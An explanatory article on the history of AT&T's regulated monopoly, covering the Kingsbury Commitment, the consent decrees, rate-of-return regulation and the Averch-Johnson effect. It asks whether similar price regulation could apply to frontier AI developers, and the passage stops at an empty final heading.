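# The AT&amp;T regulated monopoly and Bell Labs as a model for governing AI developers

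## What was the AT&amp;T bargain, and why is it compared with AI?

For most of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) provided most of the telephone service in the United States. Under the AT&T bargain, governments tolerated this near-monopoly in return for public duties. Regulators supervised the company's prices, the law required it to serve anyone who made a reasonable request, and a court settlement later opened its patents to other firms and kept it out of other industries.

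The AT&T bargain grew out of a 1913 letter from AT&T to the US Attorney General, state and federal statutes, and a 1956 court decree, rather than a single signed contract. It ended on 1 January 1984, when AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle an antitrust case. Some writers on AI now look to this history for ways to govern frontier developers, the companies training AI models that are among today's most capable.

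### The Bell System

AT&T began in 1885 as a subsidiary of Alexander Graham Bell's telephone company, set up to build long-distance lines, and became the parent of the whole group, known as the Bell System, at the end of 1899. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, lists four parts of the system in its history *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*: the local operating companies, the long-distance department Long Lines, the manufacturer Western Electric, and the research arm Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs.

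A call from Boston to Chicago in 1973 would have used all four parts of the Bell System. A pair of wires connected the caller's telephone to a switching office of New England Telephone, the local operating company, which usually owned the telephone as well. Long Lines then carried the call between cities by cable or microwave radio, and Illinois Bell, the operating company in Chicago, connected it to the right line. Western Electric had probably made the telephones, switches and transmission gear, and Bell Labs did the research and design behind such equipment.

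The U.S. Department of Justice described the Bell System's size in its *Complaint* of November 1974, which opened the case that broke the system up. At the end of 1973, Bell's operating companies served about 113 million telephones, 82 percent of the national total. Some 1,705 independent companies served the rest. More than 90 percent of interstate calls travelled at least partly over Bell facilities. AT&T held all the voting shares in 17 of the 23 operating companies that the Department listed, but only 17.1 percent of the company that served Connecticut.

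Contracts, as well as share ownership, tied the Bell companies together. Under its "License Contracts", AT&T gave each operating company the use of its patents, its research results, and advice on nearly every part of the business. Under separate supply contracts, Western Electric made or bought the equipment that the operating companies ordered. Of Western Electric's $7.0 billion in sales in 1973, $6.2 billion went to the Bell System. One part of the group therefore set the price of equipment that another part bought, and telephone customers eventually paid for it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the federal telephone regulator, admitted in the early 1970s that it could not effectively regulate those equipment prices.

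Just before its break-up, AT&T employed nearly a million people. Its assets of $150 billion exceeded those of General Motors, Ford, General Electric, IBM, Xerox and Coca-Cola combined, according to American Heritage's *Breaking the Connection* (1985).

### Four terms from telephone law

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more firms. In telephony, the argument for a natural monopoly started from the cost of laying wire. Suppose wiring a town costs *F* and serving each of its *n* customers costs a further *c*. One company can serve the town for *F* + *cn*. Two companies that each wire the whole town and split the customers spend 2*F* + *cn*, because they lay two sets of wires. When *F* is very large and *c* very small, the bigger company can also undersell the smaller one, because it spreads *F* over more customers.

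*Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy* (Nuechterlein and Shelanski, 2025) distinguishes this cost advantage from network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as more people join. Its example is a midwestern city in 1900 with two telephone companies whose lines do not connect. A new subscriber would rather join the company with 80 percent of the lines than the one with 20 percent, because most of the people they might want to call are on the larger network. A regulator can remove much of that advantage by ordering the two companies to connect their lines, but this does not reduce the cost of digging a second set of trenches.

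AT&T regarded itself as a natural monopoly, and policymakers mostly agreed until the 1970s. Yet after its basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent exchanges opened, and by 1907 the independents had nearly 3 million telephones against the Bell System's 3.1 million. Prices fell, but many towns ended up with two systems, and a business that wanted to reach all its customers had to pay for both. The claim that telephone service could only ever have one supplier was therefore partly a forecast, and AT&T had an interest in people believing it.

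A common carrier is a firm with a legal duty to serve anyone who asks, on reasonable and equal terms. The Communications Act of 1934, now part of *Title 47* of the U.S. Code, requires interstate telephone companies to provide service "upon reasonable request". Their charges must be "just and reasonable", they may not discriminate unjustly between customers or places, and they must publish their price schedules and file them with the FCC. A common carrier doesn't have to be a monopoly, and by the early 1970s several smaller ones were competing with AT&T to lease private lines to businesses.

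A consent decree is a court order whose terms the two sides of a lawsuit have negotiated. The judge approves it without deciding who was right, but it binds like any other judgment, and the court can punish a party that breaks it. AT&T and the government settled this way in 1956, without AT&T admitting anything. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey later noted in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc.* (1981) that, at the time of the settlement, the court had heard no testimony and had ruled on no question of fact or law.

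A line-of-business limit bars a firm from markets outside a defined field. The one in the 1956 decree kept AT&T out of the computer business, a concession its managers did not consider very important at the time. Such limits are usually meant to keep a firm from using its power in one market to gain an advantage in another. In *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co.*, Judge Harold Greene (1983) explained that similar limits were placed on the local companies AT&T was about to give up because a firm that controls the only local lines could use them to gain an unfair advantage over competitors in other businesses.

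### A letter, two statutes and two decrees

| Date | What AT&T gained | What AT&T owed or gave up |
|---|---|---|
| 1913: Kingsbury Commitment (letter) | Settlement of an antitrust dispute | Sale of its Western Union stake, limits on buying rivals, long-distance connections for independents |
| 1921: Willis-Graham Act (statute) | Freedom to merge with other telephone companies, despite federal laws against it, once a federal commission approved | A public hearing and a finding of public benefit for each merger |
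| 1934: Communications Act (statute) | No new privilege; its existing position continued | Common carrier duties and FCC supervision of interstate service |
| 1956: consent decree | The end of a 1949 antitrust suit, with Western Electric still in the group | Patent licences for other firms and a limit to regulated communications |
| 1984: break-up (decree approved in 1982) | Release from the 1956 limits | Its local operating companies |

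The Kingsbury Commitment, named after AT&T vice-president Nathan Kingsbury, was a promise the company made in a letter to the Attorney General on 19 December 1913. In a note of the same day, *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, President Woodrow Wilson (1913) was pleased that AT&T should "volunteer to adjust the business to the conditions of competition". The commitment was easy to loosen. The Attorney General's office allowed AT&T to buy a competing system as early as 1914, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*.

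The Willis-Graham Act (U.S. Congress, 1921) gave legal protection to a larger AT&T by letting telephone companies ask the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated railways and interstate telephone service, to approve a merger. If the commission found the merger good for customers and in the public interest, federal laws that would have forbidden it no longer applied. Of the five dates in the table, 1921 is when the government most plainly set competition law aside, though popular accounts of the bargain tend to give it less space than 1913.

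The decrees came out of lawsuits. In the case that ended in 1956, the government had asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T, but it settled for patent licences and a limit on AT&T's lines of business. The 1984 break-up was legally an amendment to that settlement, which is why its text is titled *Modification of Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982).

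State commissions and federal statutes controlled telephone prices, and much of this regulatory system predated the 1913 letter. Neither that letter nor the 1956 decree set the price of a call, although a common short version of this history has the government granting AT&T a monopoly in 1913 and fixing its prices in exchange. Wallsten (2007), in *Telecommunications Regulation in U.S. States*, found that only Louisiana had an agency with authority over telephone companies in 1902, and that 39 states had one by 1913. Congress had given the Interstate Commerce Commission authority over interstate telephone service in 1910.

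The 1934 Act moved federal regulation of telephone service to the FCC. Its original section 2(b), reprinted in the FCC's *Communications Act of 1934, as Amended*, denied the commission power over charges for calls within a state. The same telephones, wires and switches carried both local and interstate calls, so regulators had to split the cost of each between the two services before anyone could work out a fair price for either. A speaker at a U.S. Congress hearing in the early 1970s called the result a situation of "extreme complexity".

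The 1956 decree relied on these regulators but did not add to their powers. The trade weekly Broadcasting Telecasting reported at the time that AT&T had agreed to stay within communications services under federal and state common carrier regulation. In effect, the decree confined the company to businesses that price regulators already oversaw. A government that copied only the letter or only the decree would get no price control.

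### Why people compare it with AI

Many businesses depend on a few leading frontier AI firms. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of foundation models, the general models on which other companies build applications. Those companies pay for access and may then have to compete with their supplier's own products, much as AT&T's long-distance competitors in the 1970s had to reach customers over AT&T's local lines. In *AI as a Public Utility*, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2026) starts from a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of a future in which "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". Sitaraman notes that American law never had a checklist for public utilities. Lawyers instead compared a business with existing utilities, which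 typically supplied a service that many other activities needed, in a market where competition worked badly. AI plausibly fits that description, but the category once included slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses, so classifying AI as a utility gives a regulator little guidance on what to do. AI companies are also compared with Bell Labs for their research. The blogger distressedscientists, in *The Next Bell Labs*, observes that the leading AI companies work at the intersection of nearly every scientific and commercial field, but doubts that any single laboratory will dominate as Bell Labs did.

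The bargain also has a political attraction. Many people want governments to have some hold over AI companies, but the most direct ways of getting it are drastic. Axios' *Sanders says OpenAI should be broken up* (2025) reports an interview in which Senator Bernie Sanders called for the breakup, and cites AT&T as a precedent. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for turning the companies into national laboratories if they fail financially. The AT&T bargain seems to offer a middle option, in which a company stays private and whole but takes on public duties. Some of the duties now under discussion closely follow telephone law. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to bar model providers from "unjust discrimination", the phrase Congress used for telephone companies in 1934. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell.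 What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) credits such access rules with helping the early internet grow over telephone lines. Not everyone sees concentration in AI as a problem to fix, either. Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, argue that a little market power in the industry might be a good thing, since it has few players and still innovates quickly.

A proposal to repeat the exchange would have to specify what the government would offer, what the developer would owe, and whether the arrangement would last. The government might offer permission to merge or cooperate in ways that antitrust law could otherwise forbid, or a federal law that displaces state rules on AI. The developer's duties might include safety testing, or access for customers and competitors on equal terms. AT&T's record gives some reason to doubt that such an arrangement would last. The Justice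 Department sued to break up the Bell System in 1949 and again in 1974, while other parts of the same government still regulated it as a monopoly and the Defense Department asked for it to be kept intact.

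## What did AT&T give and get in 1913?

The Justice Department first sued AT&T under the antitrust laws in 1913, almost twenty years after the company's basic patents expired and let independent competitors into the market. According to *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum* (Pai, 2013), AT&T's share of American telephones fell from 95 percent in 1894 to 49 percent in 1907. Its reported return on investment fell from 46 percent under the patents to 8 percent. Customers benefited, as the number of telephones in the country grew from about 270,000 in 1894 to about six million in 1907.

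Theodore Vail became AT&T's president in 1907 and set out to end competition, largely by buying competitors. His slogan, which entered the company's national advertising in 1908, was "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". Broadband Breakfast points out that by universal service he meant a single network on which every subscriber could call every other, not cheap or subsidised telephones. In 1910 he told shareholders that competition and regulation were "inconsistent with each other". He argued that a single regulated company could put all its investment into one network and earn a steady return, which would attract the money to extend it.

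AT&T caused part of the problem Vail described. Two systems in one town were a nuisance mainly because they did not connect, and AT&T often refused to connect them. In 1912 it persuaded Ohio's state commission not to require a connection.

Vail was also arguing against public ownership, which was a serious possibility in 1913. Albert Burleson, the Postmaster General, wanted the federal government to own the interstate wires, and some members of Congress agreed. Because these advocates also favoured a single system, Vail could present a regulated private monopoly as a way to get the same benefits without a government takeover.

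### What AT&T promised

The Kingsbury Commitment covered Western Union, purchases of competitors, and long-distance connections for independents. In 1909, AT&T had bought about 30 percent of Western Union, the dominant US telegraph company, and Vail had become president of both. To keep its promise, AT&T sold the shares at a loss, for $60 each. The sale did little harm to its main business, since Western Union had never competed successfully in long-distance telephony. Some people thought the public would lose more than AT&T did. In *Interview with George Perkins, December 1913* (1913), the financier George Perkins complained that the government was disrupting a cooperative arrangement that had given customers the night letter, a cheap overnight telegram.

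The promise about purchases was stricter than many later accounts suggest. Broadband Breakfast and Public Knowledge's *100th Anniversary of the Kingsbury Commitment* (2013) both say that AT&T agreed not to make purchases if the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) objected. In the letter, AT&T ruled out taking control of any competing telephone company. It offered to consult the Justice Department or the ICC only about purchases it had already made or signed but not yet completed. It remained free to buy companies that did not compete with it.

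The connection terms contained most of the fine print:

- An independent company had to supply its own trunk line to the nearest Bell long-distance switchboard, and Bell operators controlled the entire call.
- Bell's regional companies would connect a call only to an exchange more than fifty miles away.
- The caller paid Bell's normal toll plus ten cents.
- The call had to travel over Bell wires for the whole distance wherever Bell had a line.

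AT&T waived the fifty-mile minimum and the ten-cent charge for calls over its own long-distance lines, not those of its regional companies. Short accounts of the letter often omit this. An independent's subscriber could call a Bell subscriber but, according to Broadband Breakfast, not the other way around.

These terms did little for a town with two systems. Subscribers most often wanted to call people nearby, inside the fifty-mile limit, and a shop that wanted calls from Bell customers still needed a Bell telephone. Pai adds that the offer gave the independents less reason to build their own long-distance network. Anyone who wanted to compete with AT&T in long distance would have needed to reproduce its whole network.

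### The lawsuit in Oregon

Accounts of 1913 disagree about whether the government had already sued AT&T. Broadband Breakfast writes that the letter stopped the government from suing, while Pai and Public Knowledge describe the letter as settling a suit. Court records and newspapers of the time show that there was a suit, but that it covered only one region.

The government filed its antitrust case against AT&T in the federal court in Portland, Oregon, in July 1913. The Bell System acknowledged the suit that September in a newspaper notice, *Mutual Relations, and Interests of the Bell System and Public* (Morning Enterprise, 1913). The government alleged that AT&T and its subsidiaries had cut prices below cost, or threatened to, in Oregon, Washington, Montana and Idaho. It also alleged that they had pushed independents into exclusive contracts, and had bought some companies and then cut or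 degraded their connections to others (U.S. Department of Justice, *The United States' Motion and Memorandum Regarding Termination of Legacy Antitrust Judgments*, 2019). The historian Richard John, in *One Great Medium*, calls this the first antitrust lawsuit against AT&T and treats the December settlement as its result.

The Oregon suit continued after the letter. According to a press report of March 1914, *Telephone Trust Is Dissolved*, an assistant to the Attorney General took up the suit soon afterward and negotiated for several weeks. AT&T then accepted a court decree, which Judge Robert Bean signed on 26 March 1914. AT&T was therefore under a binding court order in the Pacific Northwest, in addition to the nationwide promise it had made to the Attorney General.

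The court order was much tougher. Bean's *Decree* for the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon found that the defendants had combined to monopolise telephone service between the north-western states. It gave Bell's Pacific company 90 days to sell its roughly two-thirds stake in a competitor, the Northwestern Long Distance Telephone Company. It also banned contracts under which local companies sent all their long-distance calls over Bell lines. Bell had to connect its competitors in both directions, on terms substantially similar to those its own customers received. In Seattle, customers could choose which company carried a long-distance call. If they named none, the Bell operator had to ask, and the competitor could station an employee at the switchboard to listen.

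The one thing Bean did not try to undo was Bell's mixing of its own equipment with that of the companies it had bought in Seattle, Tacoma and Bellingham. He accepted that separating the two was impractical.

### How the promises came apart

The Attorney General first loosened the national promise in his annual report for 1914, where he accepted mergers of competing local exchanges, even when a Bell company was the buyer. History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* explains that he thought interstate competition would survive because the merged exchange would connect with every long-distance line. In 1917 the Justice Department went further and let AT&T buy a competing company if it sold an equal number of telephones to independents elsewhere. Bell and the independents then traded territory, and more towns ended up with a single telephone company.

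History of Computer Communications reproduces AT&T's own figures, which show how its buying changed with the rules. The counting method changed several times, so the periods are only roughly comparable.

| Period | Telephones bought | Telephones sold | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 135,924 | 42,645 | No special limit |
| 1913 | 19,187 | 16,617 | Lawsuit from July, letter in December |
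| 1914–16 | 89,045 | 32,766 | The letter, loosened in 1914 |
| 1917 | 131,853 | 10,333 | Equal-exchange rule introduced |
| 1918–19 | 161,436 | 181,982 | Equal-exchange rule, with a year of postal control |
| 1920 | 41,085 | 8,337 | Equal-exchange rule, at least formally |
| 1921–34 | 1,118,447 | 150,677 | Willis-Graham Act from 1921 |

Government pressure seems to have slowed AT&T's buying for a few years. It bought fewer telephones from 1914 through 1916 than in 1912 alone. In 1918 and 1919 it sold more than it bought, in keeping with the equal-exchange rule. But in 1920, a year before Congress changed the law, it bought almost five telephones for each one it sold.

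The Post Office, under Burleson, took control of the Bell System and the other wire companies as a wartime measure from 1 August 1918 to 31 July 1919. The FCC's *Control of Telephone Communications* (1937), which collected the records, concluded that Bell's own officers had stayed in charge throughout. The Post Office guaranteed the company's expenses, including its dividends, and was soon running a deficit. On the advice of company officials, Burleson raised long-distance rates in December 1918 and local rates in March 1919. This gave AT&T nationwide the higher rates it had been seeking state by state.

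AT&T's lawyers helped the government defend the new rates in the Supreme Court. After the Court upheld them in June 1919, Vail campaigned harder for the government to return the companies with the higher rates still in place. Congress agreed to keep the rates for four months. The government lost more than $9 million over the year, which the investigators blamed on the compensation contract and how Burleson had organised control, not on inefficient officials. The episode probably made public ownership a weaker threat than it had been in 1913.

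The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 replaced what remained of the purchase limit with a requirement for ICC approval. Between 1921 and 1934 the commission approved 271 of 274 requests. Approval was close to automatic, although many of the sellers wanted to sell, and AT&T may not have proposed deals it expected the commission to reject.

AT&T's purchases in 1921 alarmed the independents, so the company made them another promise. In June 1922 it wrote to the president of their trade association that it would buy or merge only where public convenience demanded it. This letter, known as the Hall Memorandum, calmed the independents, but AT&T bought 124,611 telephones the following year and sold 3,386.

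The Bell System had about half the country's telephones in 1907, 64 percent in 1921 and 83 percent in 1939. By 1939 it also had 98 percent of the long-distance wire. Purchases account for only part of the rise after 1921. The telephones AT&T bought between 1921 and 1934, minus those it sold, equaled about 7 percent of all the telephones in the country in 1921, while its share grew by 19 percentage points between 1921 and 1939. The rest must have come mostly from Bell adding customers faster than the independents did.

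### A disguised monopoly, or a settlement that officials undid?

In his speech on the letter's hundredth anniversary, Pai, then an FCC commissioner, called the Kingsbury Commitment "a wolf in sheep's clothing". On this view, AT&T gave up things it did not need and received government approval for its plan to consolidate the industry. The territory swaps kept the independent companies alive but ended competition between them and Bell. Public Knowledge marked the same anniversary by praising the letter as one of the first federal steps towards a general duty to connect networks. It credits that duty with later making the dial-up modem and the internet possible.

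Pai is persuasive about the connection terms, which favoured Bell at nearly every point, but less so about the government's aims in 1913. The letter gave AT&T no protection from new competitors, and anyone could still string wires. The independents welcomed it as "a gift from Santa Claus Bell". In the Northwest, the same Justice Department obtained an order against exclusive contracts and forced Bell to sell a long-distance competitor, which the department would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to set up a monopoly.

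The Oregon decree contained an exception from the beginning, so it's too simple to say that later officials undid a sound settlement. If public authorities decided within three months that Spokane should have one telephone system, Bell could ask to keep the competing exchange there. The city council decided that in June 1914, and Bean agreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Order Modifying Decree* of September 1914. A second judge let Bell absorb its competitor in Portland and three smaller towns in the same court's *Order Modifying Decree* of January 1919. Both judges required Bell to keep its local exchanges open to competing long-distance companies. The government seems to have given up on local competition almost at once and hoped that long-distance competition would survive without it.

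By 1922 Northwestern, the Oregon company that Bell had been forced to sell, still owed Bell $295,000 from the sale and could not raise its revenue enough to pay. The Morning Oregonian's *Phone Companies to Unite* (1922) reported that Bean had approved a 15-year lease of Northwestern's lines to Bell, with an option to buy, and called this "a direct reversal" of the government's earlier attitude. Northwestern's failure, even with access to Bell's exchanges, is some evidence for Vail's view that a second network could not cover its costs, but it was hardly a fair test because the company began its independence in debt to its main competitor.

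The two settlements also show that a promise's effect depends heavily on who can enforce it. AT&T made its commitments while it faced a lawsuit and a campaign for public ownership, but by 1921 neither put much pressure on it. An independent company with a complaint about the national promise had no court order to rely on, and the Attorney General could reinterpret the promise in an annual report. In Oregon, Bell had to ask a judge to approve each change, and the judges attached conditions to their approval in 1914 and 1919.

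Yet the judges granted all three of Bell's requests. In 1922 the ICC and the authorities of both states supported the lease, and nobody opposed it in court. An AI developer's voluntary commitment would have the same weakness as the Kingsbury letter if only the officials who accepted it could hold the developer to it. Putting the commitment into a court order would help, but someone outside the government would also need the right to object when officials changed their minds, and enough at stake to use that right.

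## How were AT&T's prices regulated, and would the method work for an AI developer?

State commissions set AT&T's prices for local service, and federal regulators supervised its charges for calls between states. The FCC took over the federal role from the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1934. At its first meeting, in July, its telephone division ordered all interstate carriers to file their charges by 1 September, according to Heinl Radio Business Letter's *Commission Girds Itself for Telephone Investigation* (1934).

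A price list doesn't show whether a price is reasonable, and for three decades the FCC mostly dealt with that question by negotiating informally with AT&T. EBSCO's account of the period describes a tacit agreement of "surveillance and negotiation". The agreement broke down in 1965. Pacific Telephone, AT&T's company in California, seemed to have overcharged its customers, and people suspected AT&T of doing the same elsewhere. The FCC opened a formal investigation over AT&T's objections and ruled on the company's overall return in the *Interim Decision and Order* (1967). The magazine article *Dial M for Money* gives the permitted return as 7 to 7.5 percent.

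By November 1969 the commission had gone back to informal talks, which led to $150 million of cuts in long-distance rates. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented from the FCC (1969) decision, which he described as the product of "informal negotiations with the Bell System".

### From costs to a telephone bill

Regulators used a method called rate-of-return regulation, which sets prices so that a company recovers its costs plus a fixed return on approved investment. They call that investment the rate base. For a telephone company it consists mainly of wires, switches and buildings, at their original cost minus the depreciation that customers have already paid. The formula is:

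allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Suppose a telephone company has a rate base of $1 billion. It spends $300 million a year on wages and other operating costs, its plant loses $50 million of value a year, and it pays $50 million a year in taxes. If the regulator allows a return of 8 percent on the rate base, the company may collect another $80 million, for a total of $480 million. With 2 million identical lines, each customer pays $240 a year, or $20 a month. American Affairs describes this kind of regulation as "one big division problem", in which costs are divided by the volume of service.

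The return has to pay both lenders and shareholders. If half the company's money comes from loans at 6 percent and half from shareholders who receive 10 percent, the average return is 8 percent. A regulator can look up the interest on the loans, but has to estimate what shareholders would accept. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, studied four decades of American electricity and gas cases. They found that companies and regulators usually agreed closely on the cost of debt and were much further apart on the return to shareholders. Regulators often settled on whole numbers, although a fraction of a percentage point can be worth millions of dollars.

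A regulator applies the formula in a proceeding called a rate case. The company submits its planned spending, often for the next three to five years, and the regulator decides which costs are reasonable. The regulator usually bases prices on one twelve-month period, called the test year, and those prices apply until the next case.

### Why a regulated company might buy too much equipment

Suppose the telephone company's shareholders would have accepted a return of 8 percent instead of 10. The company's true cost of capital is then 7 percent, but it still earns 8 percent on its rate base. To handle more calls, it can either hire staff for $11 million a year or buy $100 million of equipment that lasts twenty years. The equipment's true cost in the first year is $12 million ($5 million in depreciation and $7 million for the use of investors' money), so hiring is cheaper.

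The company would still rather buy the equipment. It recovers wages in full but earns no profit on them, whereas the equipment earns $1 million more than investors require. Customers therefore pay $13 million for work that staff could have done for $11 million.

This is the Averch-Johnson effect, named after the economists Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*. Call the allowed return *s* and the true cost of capital *r*. An unregulated firm buys plant until the last dollar's worth adds *r* to its yearly revenue. A firm whose profits the regulator limits keeps buying until the last dollar's worth adds only

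*r* − λ(*s* − *r*) / (1 − λ)

λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the extra profit the firm would make if the regulator relaxed the limit by one dollar. When *s* is greater than *r*, this expression is smaller than *r*. The firm therefore acts as if equipment were cheaper than it is, and uses too much of it relative to labour.

Averch and Johnson, who applied their model to the telephone and telegraph industry, also showed that a regulated firm could gain by entering a second regulated market even if it lost money there. The new plant enlarges the rate base, so the firm can collect more from customers in its original market. The firm might also drive out competitors with lower costs.

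Early tests gave mixed results. *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry* (Courville, 1974) compared electric power plants and found the effect "strongly confirmed". *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects* (Petersen, 1975) found that costs and capital's share of them rose as the allowed return approached the true cost of capital. This fits the model, in which a firm earning one cent on each extra dollar of plant needs more plant to make a given profit than a firm earning three cents. A stricter regulator can therefore make the waste worse. Other researchers in the 1970s found no such bias, and economists came to regard the evidence as weak.

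*Rate of return regulation revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026) offers newer evidence for the effect. A rise of one percentage point in the return on equity went with 2 to 4 percent more capital, compared with 3 to 4 percent in the 2025 version. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that excessive returns cost American consumers an average of $7 billion a year, but most of that comes from the high return itself and relatively little from overbuilding. All these tests concern energy companies, so they show that the incentive can matter, but not how much equipment AT&T bought because of it.

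### Buying from yourself

AT&T could also enlarge the rate base through the prices that Western Electric charged AT&T's operating companies. Suppose Western makes a switch for $90 million and sells it to an operating company for $100 million, earning AT&T's group a $10 million profit. The operating company puts the full $100 million into its rate base, so customers repay Western's profit through depreciation and also pay a return on it. At 8 percent, the return on that profit is $800,000 in the first year.

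The Illinois commission thought Western's prices were too high, and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1930 as *Smith v. Illinois Bell Tel. Co.* AT&T owned 99 percent of Illinois Bell and about the same share of Western. It also charged Illinois Bell 4.5 percent of its gross revenue for renting instruments and for engineering, financial and other services. Other manufacturers charged more than Western did, but the Court wanted to know what Western earned on its sales to Bell companies and what AT&T's services cost to provide. After a long examination, the lower court found Western's prices fair, except for a 10.2 percent increase in November 1930. The Supreme Court noted this finding when the case returned in 1934.

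Some states went further. The California Public Utilities Commission (1970) described a rule it had adopted in 1964. When it calculated Pacific Telephone's rates, it counted Western's profit on sales to Pacific only up to the return that Pacific was allowed to earn. Pacific had opposed such an adjustment in every rate case since 1949. The commission also put the burden of proof on the utility, especially for payments to a company that controlled it. In *City of Ft. Smith v. Southwestern Bell Telephone Company*, the Arkansas Supreme Court held that Southwestern Bell could not complain about a 6 percent return until it disclosed Western's profits on equipment used in the state.

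These rules worked indirectly, by keeping some of Western's profit out of the rates customers paid. In 1938 Paul Walker, an FCC commissioner who had led a long investigation of the Bell System, asked Congress for power to regulate Western itself as a public utility. Time's *Faults Found* reported the angry reply of AT&T's president, Walter Gifford, who called the investigation "one-sided from start to finish". Western's prices remained outside the FCC's direct control.

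### Price caps

Rate cases accidentally gave companies a reason to cut costs, because prices stayed fixed between cases and a company could keep any savings until the next one. Price caps do this deliberately. The regulator sets a starting price and lets it change each year by the rate of inflation minus a fixed percentage, *X*, which stands for the efficiency gains the regulator expects. With inflation at 3 percent and *X* at 5 percent, a $20 telephone bill has to fall to $19.60.

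If a company under a price cap lowers its costs faster than the cap requires, it keeps the difference, whether it saved on equipment or on wages, so the cap gives it no reason to favor spending on equipment. Britain used a price cap for British Telecom in 1984, and the FCC adopted one for AT&T's long-distance service in 1989, after the break-up.

A company under a price cap can also save money by letting its service get worse, so the regulator has to watch quality. The regulator also has to choose *X*. If it raises *X* whenever profits look high, the company learns that it won't get to keep its savings, and the system becomes more like rate-of-return regulation again.

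### A rate case for an AI developer

A frontier developer's rate base would consist largely of data centres and chips. Suppose a developer has just spent $20 billion on buildings and power equipment that should last twenty years, and $30 billion on chips that should last five. Yearly depreciation is $1 billion on the buildings and power equipment and $6 billion on the chips. The table compares this imaginary developer with the telephone company, using the token as the unit of sale. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes.

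| | Telephone company | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Rate base | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| Operating costs | $300 million | $15 billion |
| Depreciation | $50 million | $7 billion |
| Taxes | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Allowed return | 8%, or $80 million | 10%, or $5 billion |
| Allowed revenue | $480 million | $28 billion |
| Yearly sales | 2 million lines | 14 quadrillion tokens |
| Price | $20 a month per line | $2 per million tokens |

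The arithmetic works just as well for the developer. The trouble is in deciding what numbers to put in.

If investors would have accepted 9 percent, every extra $10 billion of chips would bring the developer $100 million a year in excess profit. The developer could also improve its models by paying researchers to find more efficient training methods, but it would earn no profit on their salaries. Rent is also an operating cost, so the developer would have a reason to own computers even where renting them was cheaper. An unnecessary telephone exchange mostly wasted money, but unnecessary chips can train more capable models, so a government that wanted more cautious AI development might end up rewarding less cautious development.

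It's hard to say how large this effect would be. If developers responded as energy companies do, one more percentage point of return on equity would add perhaps $1–2 billion to a $50 billion rate base. That is small compared with current investment. Goldstein and Salib (2026) write in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that frontier companies already put all their profits, and hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, into research and development. The developer could also build too little, if the regulator allowed a return below what investors require. Nobody has a good estimate of that return for a regulated AI company.

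A regulator could refuse to let a developer charge customers for data centres it considered unnecessary. But according to the theoretical model in *Disallowances and overcapitalization in the U.S. electric utility industry*, such refusals can sometimes make overbuilding worse. Electric utilities may also contribute to overbuilding. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) argues that government-set rates already encourage them to pursue data centre growth at the public's expense. If both industries were regulated under the formula, the developer would earn a return on the data centre and the utility would earn one on the power lines that served it.

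Timing would probably cause more trouble than overbuilding. Suppose the regulator approves a price of $2 per million tokens to match the developer's cost, and that cost then halves every year. After two years the approved price is four times the cost, which has fallen to 50 cents, and the developer has little reason to start a new rate case. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that energy companies waited longer to start a new case when the existing terms favoured them, and that allowed returns rose faster when the cost of capital went up than they fell when it went down. According to Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI*, electricity regulators already have difficulty keeping up with AI because a data centre takes about 18 months to build, while power plants take years.

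A price cap would help only if the regulator could predict how fast costs would fall. Suppose a developer's price and cost both start at $2, and the regulator lowers the cap by 50 percent a year. After two years, the cap is 50 cents. If costs fell by 70 percent a year, the developer now spends 18 cents to provide what it sells for 50. If they fell by only 30 percent a year, it spends 98 cents. Telephone regulators could be wrong about *X* by a point or two without doing much damage, but nobody can forecast AI costs that precisely.

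Chips also become outdated before they wear out. If the developer replaced its $30 billion of chips after three years instead of five, it would still have $12 billion to recover. The regulator could make customers pay for the old chips, or it could make investors take the loss, in which case investors would ask for a higher return next time.

Finally, the regulator would have to choose a unit to price. Altman's comparison of AI with electricity is weak here because a kilowatt-hour is the same whichever power plant produced it, while a token from a small model is worth much less than one from the best model. Models also differ in how many tokens they need to answer the same question. Under a price limit per token, a developer could earn more by making answers longer or by quietly substituting a cheaper model. A price per completed task would remove the incentive to pad answers, but someone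 would have to define the task and judge whether the model had completed it.

This difficulty is less serious for the developer's total revenue. Harvard Law Today's *How data centers may lead to higher electricity bills* explains that a rate case begins by setting the total amount the utility will collect from all its customers. A regulator could limit an AI developer's overall profit in this way and leave the developer some freedom over individual prices. The regulator would still need rules for dividing costs among very different products, and telephone regulators found this difficult even for local and long-distance calls.

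The Western Electric problem would also arise with some AI developers. Google designs its own AI chips, so a regulator setting prices for its models would have to work out how much its chip business earned on the chips those models use. California's rule could be a starting point, but Google's chip, cloud and model businesses share engineers and buildings, and Google could divide the shared costs among them in many defensible ways.

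### Paying for safety through the formula

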